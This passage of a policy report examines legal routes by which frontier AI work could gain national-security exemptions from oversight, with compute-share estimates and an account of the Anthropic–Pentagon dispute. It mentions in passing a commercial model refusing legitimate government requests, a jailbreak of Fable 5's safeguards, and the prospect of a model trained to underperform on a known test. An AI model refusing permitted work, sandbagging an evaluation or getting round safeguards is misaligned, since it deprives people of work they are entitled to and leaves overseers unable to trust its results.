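If an intelligence agency installs a model that the public also uses, only the agency's copy is exempt. The developer must still send California incident reports and risk summaries for the model. If the training is exempt, there may never be a civilian version, and people outside the programme may have no chance to examine the model while it is acquiring its tendencies.

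Six routes lead to one or both results. The table lists the third route, secrecy by statute, in two rows because its two laws work differently.

| Route | Who decides | How fast | Oversight functions it removes or weakens | How it ends | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or intelligence contract | The agency, with the company's consent | When the agency starts using the system | Approval, publication, remedy | The contract ends or the use changes | Only training on the agency's behalf |
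| Classification | An authorised official | At once; within 30 days for a contractor's material | Publication; inspection and remedy for people without clearance | Usually after 10 to 25 years | Only if the government owns, controls or commissioned the information |
| Invention secrecy order | A defence agency, through the Commissioner of Patents | After a patent application | Publication | After a year, unless renewed | No |
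| Nuclear secrecy | Nobody; it is automatic | When the information comes into existence | Publication; possibly state rules on nuclear risks | The government declassifies the information | Possibly the model's weights |
| National laboratory or secure government computing | The Energy Department or another agency, with the developer | Months | Approval, publication, remedy | The developer leaves, if the model holds no secrets | Yes, if the training moves there |
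| Government ownership or direction | The president, probably with Congress for ownership | Hours for an order; much longer for ownership | Up to all five under ownership | A sale, a new law or a withdrawn order | Yes under ownership |
| A task entrusted by an EU government | The national government | When the government assigns the task | All five for the system | The government withdraws the task | Disputed |

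### Defence and intelligence contracts

An agency that buys access to a model decides for itself whether the system running the model meets the statutory definition of a national security system. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". It gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

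The contract removes publication, remedy and approval before use, as in the earlier example of the surveillance tool. This route to national-security status is also the easiest to reverse. If the Pentagon moved a tool from a command system to the emergency desk of a military hospital, the civilian minimum practices would apply to the new use.

A contract rarely exempts a model's original training, because a company that trains a model for general sale is not running a system on an agency's behalf. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new material, is more likely to be exempt. If an intelligence agency paid the company to fine-tune its model on intercepted messages, the servers used for this work would probably be part of a national security system, but those used for the earlier training would not.

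Under NSPM-11, agencies normally adapt commercial models, but they may develop AI internally where "security or mission limitations" make a commercial product unsuitable. Current US policy therefore favours exempt deployment and fine-tuning over exempt training from scratch. Fine-tuning can still introduce a fault, as it did with the model that learned to skip long messages, and no civilian customer would then use the faulty version.

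### Classification under Executive Order 13526

Classification makes information secret, but it does not cancel a duty to test a model or report its failures. The main rules are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Obama signed as Executive Order 13526. Under the order, only an official with classification authority can newly classify information. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, including "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".

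The government must also own the information, control it, or have had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money and data normally meets none of these conditions. An official could not classify the model's weights just because the official thought they were dangerous.

The order also protects basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". A paper on why neural networks generalise would probably qualify, but one on how well a model breaks into military networks would not. The ownership condition would still protect the second paper if the government had no part in the work.

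Civilian AI work becomes classified mainly when the government takes part in it. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it immediately and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide. If the agency classifies it, the classification can spread to other documents without a new official decision, because anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the summary.

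Civilian AI work could acquire national-security status through government testing. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Because the government produces the test and the results, it can classify both while the model remains private property. A company could then learn that its model has dangerous capabilities but be unable to tell a state regulator the results.

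In August 2026 the White House also decided to keep the framework for these reviews secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is fair, because an adversary could train a model to underperform on a known test but would gain much less from knowing which agency runs the test and how a company can dispute the result.

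Classification can also bring a deployment under the full exemption, because any tool on a permanently classified network counts as part of a national security system.

Of the routes that rely on secrecy, this one has the most detailed limits. Officials must set a declassification date, by default ten years ahead and otherwise up to twenty-five. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People with authorised access can challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel and then appeal to an interagency panel. But the default ten-year period is longer than ChatGPT has existed, and outside researchers without access cannot use the challenge procedure.

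### Patent secrecy and nuclear information

The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government restrict information that it neither owns nor paid for. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows defence agencies any private patent application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation from the agency.

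An order lasts for one year, and the Commissioner renews it if the agency confirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. But under the statute, any order issued or in effect during a declared national emergency remains in force until six months after the emergency ends, even if the emergency is unrelated to the invention. Read literally, the statute would keep every current order in force because of the Iran emergency declared in 1979. Congress probably did not intend this, because the annual review would then have had no effect for more than four decades.

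*Invention Secrecy Activity*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports the Patent Office's counts of secrecy orders. New orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, when 6,471 orders were in effect. Private inventors received none of the new orders in 2024, compared with 25 the year before. The counts do not separate AI from other technologies. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* explains that some orders only prohibit export, while others require secure storage and ban all disclosure.

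A frontier developer can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, and companies commonly protect weights and training methods as trade secrets anyway. An order also does not stop the developer from training or excuse it from testing. The act could keep a new training technique out of the public literature, but it would not make a civilian laboratory an exempt programme.

Nuclear secrecy is harder to avoid because, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson apply this "born secret" rule to AI models in *AI “Born Secret”?*. The weights themselves might be born secret if anyone can download them and retrieve bomb-design information from them. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be.

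Their main precedent is a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*, which planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had combined public information with interviews. The government argued that bringing the concepts together for the first time created the danger, and a federal judge temporarily barred publication. The comparison is apt because a language model also combines scattered public facts, but the ruling does not bind other courts. Criminal penalties also require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe the information will be used to injure it.

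The Atomic Energy Act could both add to and reduce oversight of AI developers. Zhang and Henderson write that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. But they also argue that the act may displace state rules on the same nuclear risks. A state could then lose its power to ask how a company prevents its model from explaining bomb design, though it could still ask about cyberattacks.

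### National laboratories and secure government computing

Training can acquire national-security status if it moves to a government machine. The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, gives companies one way to work on such machines. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) calls for a platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing and can support "large-scale model training". Companies join through research agreements with the department and must meet its rules on access, vetting, cybersecurity and, where it applies, classification.

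Most of the Genesis Mission is civilian science. Its stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. A company does not join an exempt programme just by using the mission's platform to model battery materials.

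The same platform also has a security function. NSPM-11 orders the Energy Secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national-security purposes, including with private partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven partners promised $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $200 million from OpenAI. These contributions do not show that any company has moved its frontier training to a laboratory, but agreements and working relationships would already exist if the government asked for such a move.

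The loss of oversight would depend on the laboratory and the task. The civilian AI directive already leaves out much of the work at contractor-run laboratories such as Los Alamos, and the exclusion of national security systems would also apply to work on a classified machine. The Genesis order does little to replace that oversight. It requires the Energy Secretary to report to the president every year on the platform's status, research results and partnerships, but the report does not have to cover safety tests or incidents, or be published.

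Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 also gave officials ninety days to draw up a roadmap for access to advanced computing. The roadmap should include new high-security centres for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a new test range for national-security uses. "Operating" could mean running finished models, training new ones or both. The memorandum does not require officials to publish the roadmap, and Congress would have to fund the facilities. The test range could improve oversight if independent evaluators had access to it, but the memorandum does not mention independent evaluators.

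Moving a finished model is much easier. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal cases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. The laboratory was to run it on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network not connected to the internet. OpenAI had already trained the model elsewhere, so the move changed the status of only that copy.

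A model is easier to bring into a classified setting than to take out again. If the laboratory fine-tuned its copy on weapons data, the weights could contain secrets, and the company could not release that version to civilians even after the partnership ended. Civilian testers would never see what the fine-tuning had changed.

### Government ownership or direction

Writers on nationalisation disagree about how far the government would go. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build general AI. Aschenbrenner expected contracts or a joint venture, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke thought the government was more likely to impose a growing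 set of controls on private laboratories than to take ownership of them.

Proposals that share the label "nationalisation" differ in their legal consequences. Under Aschenbrenner's arrangement, the company would remain private, so California's law would still apply except where it strictly conflicted with the federal contract. But because the government would have commissioned the training, the weights and training records would meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526, and officials could classify them from the start.

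Full federal ownership would remove more regulation. The California and New York laws would probably not apply to a federally owned laboratory, just as they do not apply to a model that the Pentagon trains itself. That could end all five functions at state level, for both training and deployment. But ownership would be slow to arrange against a company's will. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

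Directing a company without owning it is faster than taking ownership and leaves the company's civilian duties in place. The Defense Production Act is another power the US government can use. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Biden administration used it to require information from model developers. An order to hand over test results would add oversight, but an order to build a model only for the armed forces could start an exempt programme inside a private company.

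Government ownership would be the hardest of these arrangements to reverse. A later government could sell the laboratory, but the sale would not declassify its models, and staff who had worked only on secret projects might be unable to tell the new owners what had gone wrong in that work.

### A task entrusted by an EU government

In the EU, a government that has "entrusted" a security task to a private firm can rely on the opening sentence of Article 2(3) of the AI Act. Suppose the French government asks a Paris company to build a system that finds sabotage plots in intercepted messages. The system is exempt once it works exclusively on that task. Neither party has to notify the Commission, and the exemption lasts until the government withdraws the task or the company finds a civilian customer.

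The Act does not specify how a government entrusts a task. EU state-aid law uses the same word for public services such as rural bus routes, and the Commission's rules for those services require a written act that sets out the company's obligations and their duration. A court could follow that approach and reject an unwritten understanding between a minister and a supplier. But the two laws have different purposes, and governments would resist describing secret work in documents that competition lawyers could read.

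If the company adapts a general-purpose model that it already sells, probably only the deployment is exempt. If the government entrusts it with training a new model solely for the intelligence service, the company can argue that it has placed no model on the market and that the training is itself a national-security task. The first argument is safer because it doesn't depend on how far national powers extend.

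The company would lose most of that protection if it later sold the model to hospitals. The legal duties for AI models would apply from the first sale, and the company would need records of how it had trained and tested the model, some of which the government might have classified.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

National-security powers can also add controls to civilian AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States too, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that day.

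The department did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that it had sent one (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Reuters reported, based on a copy of the letter, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

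| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | A second letter lets certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
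| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that former White House AI adviser David Sacks described the method as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the flaw was. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. The department has published no evidence that would settle the disagreement. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time.

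The letter took effect immediately because it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company without a public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually with particular customers in mind, whereas a ban on every foreign national in the world was new.

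The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department had not treated remote use of software as an export. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members doubted it already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis, as Rozenshtein explains, but it would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

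Of the five functions, the letter added little beyond approval before use. It did not require Anthropic to report incidents, admit inspectors or publish test results. It addressed misuse by foreigners, so it would not have covered a misaligned model with American users. The company later promised the government early access to new models and prompt notice of serious safeguard failures, but those promises are voluntary. The letter did not exempt Anthropic from anything, and the duties California imposes on the company continued to apply throughout.

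It also did not restrict how US agencies used the models once they had access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while the public waited for Fable 5. That same week, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so after a government request, without any licence requirement.

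## How much frontier development could move in a crisis

There appears to be no published measurement of how much frontier AI development is exempt today or could become exempt in a crisis. The closest public data are estimates by the research group Epoch AI of how much computing power the largest developers use. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers research, training and running models for customers, but it does not separate civilian from classified work. Any estimate of the exempt share therefore depends on assumptions, and a formula makes it easier to see which ones matter.

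### The formula

For a particular rule and a particular period:

exempt share = sum over all developers of (compute share × coverage × release)

- **Compute share** is the developer's part of all frontier computing power.
- **Coverage** is the fraction of the developer's work that a legal route, such as a contract or an order, could bring under national-security status within the period.
- **Release** is 1 if the rule then stops applying to that work, and 0 if it still applies.

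A developer with 30 percent of the computing power and 10 percent coverage adds three percentage points if release is 1, and nothing if release is 0.

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. These are its estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, with each developer's share of their combined total.

| Developer | Million H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Compute share |
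|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 10% |

The list leaves out Chinese developers, and the shares have changed since. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire SpaceX data centre with computing power equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chips. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of development, because much of it is used to answer customers' questions. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 computing budget on research and development.

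### Three cases

The smallest change would be a few new contracts. In May 2026 eight companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among them, and these three account for 64 percent of the computing power in the table. If each committed 1 percent of its computing power to new national-security work, about 0.6 percent of frontier computing power would move. If each committed 5 percent, about 3 percent would move. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so 1 percent of its computing power would be worth $500 million a year.

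In the second case, the government signs contracts for existing private data centres and leaves the chips, buildings and staff where they are. A few contracts could cover much of the world's AI computing power, since Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta joined the May agreements. If each developer uses half its computing power for research and development and half to serve customers, and the contracts cover only the research half, they would take in 32 percent of the five frontier developers' combined computing power with only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX taking part, and 50 percent with all five.

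The US government already describes commercial data centres as a security asset. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that when a lawsuit accused AI data centres in Mississippi of operating illegally and polluting the area, the Justice Department responded that national security required them. That argument did not exempt anyone from an AI rule, but a government could make it again in a dispute about one.

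The third case is a physical move into classified facilities. Amazon has announced nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction due to start in 2026. It covers Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles unclassified government data. The computing power in the table would need about 7 gigawatts if all of it were as efficient as OpenAI's chips. If that total triples before Amazon finishes building, the new capacity would equal about 6 percent of the tripled total, or 3 percent if only half were available for frontier development.

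The last two columns below apply the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems.

| Case | Time needed | Compute share × coverage | Exempt share if the company also sells the systems commercially | Exempt share if it supplies them only for national security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few new contracts | Weeks to months | 0.6–3% | 0 | 0.6–3% |
| Existing data centres under contract | Weeks to months | 32–50% | 0 | 32–50% |
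| Move into classified facilities | Years | 3–6% | 0 | 3–6% |

The zeros come from the word "exclusively" in the Act's exclusion. If OpenAI trained a model in a data centre under a Pentagon contract and then sold a product built on it to European hospitals, OpenAI would have to comply with the Act for that product, so the development would not have moved outside the Act's scope.

The results differ under other rules. Under California's SB 53, release is 0 for most duties in all three cases, even if the Pentagon is the only customer, and 1 only where a duty strictly conflicts with the federal contract. The White House's civilian AI directives do not cover companies' training, so an exemption from them would release nothing. The right-hand column is therefore close to a worst case for the assumptions in each row.

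Whether the companies also sell the resulting systems to civilians matters more than any other input. If they do, the three-company result for existing data centres falls to zero, however much computing power the contracts cover. Reducing the share of computing power that the contracts cover from 50 percent to 1 percent lowers the result from 32 to 0.6 percent. Using the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's computing power instead of the top lowers it only from 35 to 30 percent.

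### The commercial cost of an exempt model

Developers have a strong financial reason to keep selling to civilians. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (DefenseScoop, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, Anthropic takes in the maximum value of its contract in little more than a day. A government that wanted Anthropic to drop all its civilian customers would have to replace about $68 billion a year in revenue or force the company to comply.

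A company could reserve its newest model for intelligence agencies and keep selling the older ones. It would lose future sales of only that model, and a large contract might cover the loss.

The government could also remove the civilian customers itself. The export-control letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone the same day. If a future order kept a model off the civilian market while an agency had it under contract, the agency would be the only customer, and release could change from 0 to 1 within a day. The June letter did not have this effect because private companies regained access along with federal agencies.

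### Models kept for internal use

A company may also withhold a model for its own reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff have discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new models. Mills reports no such decision by either company. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

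Keeping a model internal does not give it national-security status. If the model writes code for the company's commercial products, it still has a civilian purpose, and release stays at 0. Mills describes a proposal in which companies would keep the strongest models to themselves but let customers use them through products for business, science and mathematics.

The estimate changes if an intelligence agency becomes the model's only user outside the company and the company stops using it for commercial work. The company would lose no existing sales, so the financial obstacle would be much smaller. If OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with the half of their computing power that goes to research and development, the exempt share would be about 24 percent. OpenAI alone would account for 14 percent, which is the more realistic figure while the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its classified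 work.

The formula would also miss some of the lost oversight, because parts of the AI Act may not cover a model that is never put on the market. The exempt share could then be zero even though those parts of the Act did not apply to the company's strongest model. SB 53 would still apply to that model.

### Limits on speed and volume

Placing an existing data centre under contract takes about as long as negotiating the contract. Staff do not need security clearances to work on unclassified data, and a system can meet the US definition of a national security system without holding any classified information.

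The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over contract terms in early 2026 gives some idea of how fast finished models can be replaced on classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Emil Michael, the department's research chief, estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. The work on Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies, had moved months earlier. Replacing a finished model is much easier than physically moving a training programme, so these dates suggest only a minimum time for such a move.

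#### People

Researchers who work with classified material need clearances. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports the Pentagon's latest averages for contractors.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a much more favorable figure of 60 days, down from 157, for investigating the most sensitive cases. This figure covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases and excludes the final decision, which now takes longer than the investigation. The number of pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

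None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 86 percent of the clearance-time data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 percent. Agencies have since corrected the method behind most of those errors.

In a crisis, officials could move AI researchers to the front of the queue for security clearances. Incomplete data from the Performance Accountability Council suggest that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, though not necessarily with access to classified files. Within the Pentagon, someone who already has a clearance can transfer in about two days. Roughly 984,000 contractor employees are in the government's continuous vetting programme, but there appears to be no public count of how many can train a frontier model. Foreign nationals generally cannot get a US clearance, which would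 exclude some of the developers' current staff.

Cleared researchers might also get less done. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not allow users to build agents. A purpose-built research facility would presumably have better tools, but somebody would have to approve and install them first.

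#### Computing capacity and power

The public does not know how much classified computing capacity already exists. The Pentagon plans to let companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The companies would bring a copy of a finished model, and only their cleared staff could have access. This is fine-tuning, which normally needs a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. The plan could therefore produce many exempt versions of a model while hardly changing the exempt share of computing power.

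New sites will take longer. In November 2026 the US Army offered to lease land at nine bases to data-centre developers. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Army will not consider a data centre without its own power supply. A data centre would not be exempt just because it was on a base, since the developer could rent the chips to civilians.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the US government could assemble 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 if it combined the private sector's AI chips and spent about the same share of national income as it did on the Apollo programme. That is more than four times the total in the table above and would be enough for a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Electricity could limit a project this large.

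The project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants have typically taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho assumed that chips would become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year and run at 40 percent utilisation. At the efficiency Epoch AI later estimated for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts at full power. Newer chips would reduce that figure, but probably not to 7.4. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, so the crisis most likely to start such a project could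 also limit its size.

The government could also rent chips that the frontier companies don't use and run a project of its own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the government could do this without taking any chips from them. The formula would count the project as a new developer with full coverage, and release would be 1 under any rule that exempts work done only for national security.

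### What scenario writers assume

Several writers have described government projects much larger than any agreement signed so far. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that advanced AI would become a decisive military technology and that China would set up a formidable programme. He thought Washington might also discover that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading American laboratories. He expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AI.

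The prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* let people bet on this forecast. Its conditions were that at least 200 core researchers move to a secure location, that the project belong mainly to national security, and that spending on computing reach a trillion dollars. By December 2026 officials were paying attention, as the June export controls and the classified-network agreements show, but no such project appears to have begun. The clearance figures suggest that 200 researchers could move within a year if officials gave them priority. The trillion-dollar cluster would take much longer, so a project that started suddenly would have to use existing private data centres first.

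*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, puts more weight on espionage and describes all the leading US laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Its argument supports government help with security more directly than it supports government ownership. Guards, vetting and protected servers would make a company's models harder to steal, and the company could still sell them to civilians, in which case release would stay at 0.

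*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a faster kind of centralisation. In one of its two endings, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to transfer much of rival companies' computing power to the leading developer, which remains a private company. The chips would stay where they are, so the transfer would not have to wait for new classified data centres or electricity supply. The legal obstacles could be considerable, since the companies would lose their main asset and have strong reason to sue.

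In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) list reasons for and against a single project. It would give spies fewer targets and end the race between Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict, because a larger American lead might let the United States slow down but might also push China to speed up. They tentatively conclude that centralisation would be bad, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people.

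People who worry more about misalignment could challenge that conclusion. Every additional project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous system, and a slow government bureaucracy might give safety researchers more time. But a government might protect several companies from spies about as well as one, which would weaken the security argument for merging them.

The exempt share would also depend on whether development is split among several projects or combined into one. With several companies, an agency can put one developer's work under national-security status while the others keep selling to civilians and reporting to California. If a single government project took over all five developers and had no civilian customers, the exempt share would be 100 percent under the AI Act's rules for systems, and regulators would have no civilian frontier developer to compare the project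 with.

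## Company safety policies and contract terms in government work

A company that sells a model to a defence or intelligence agency can write its own limits into the contract. If a national-security exemption has removed the legal limits, these may be the only ones that anyone outside the government has set. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A frontier safety framework sets out how the developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Developers also make versions of their models for government customers, with different safeguards from the public versions.

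### How a government version differs

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of one such version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner companies since March 2025.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Also shapes the model, which Anthropic tailors to government work |
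| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Bans a list of uses | Allows foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations; bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

Government customers have a practical reason to want their own version. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some legitimate requests. The Pentagon has since begun to deploy other frontier models tuned for military work, as Vincent reported in September 2026.

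Anthropic relies on the customer's honesty to uphold its usage policy for Claude Gov, because the contract gives it no means of inspection. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. If an officer used Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic might learn of it only from a journalist. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before operational use, and the Pentagon decides whether to approve it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

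### Whether safety frameworks cover these models

A frontier safety framework sets thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often revise their safety frameworks. The versions in force in late 2025 covered models based on their capabilities and how the company deployed them, and none appears to have excluded classified customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model it planned to deploy externally. It also covered changes in deployment that made an earlier assessment out of date, which should include removing safeguards for an intelligence agency. Google DeepMind's Frontier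 Safety Framework also based its coverage on "critical capability levels", whoever the customer was.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a rule better suited to government versions, which allowed the company to give trusted users a model with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, offered equivalent assurance. On Claude Gov, the Pentagon would have to do the monitoring, so Anthropic would be relying on a control it could not check.

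All three frameworks bind only the developer. If an agency fine-tunes its own copy of a model on classified data, the developer's promise to test for new dangers does not require the agency to test that copy or give the developer access to it.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over the use of Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

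On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

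Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even if unrelated to defence.

The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked those questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The morning after the determination,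 Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

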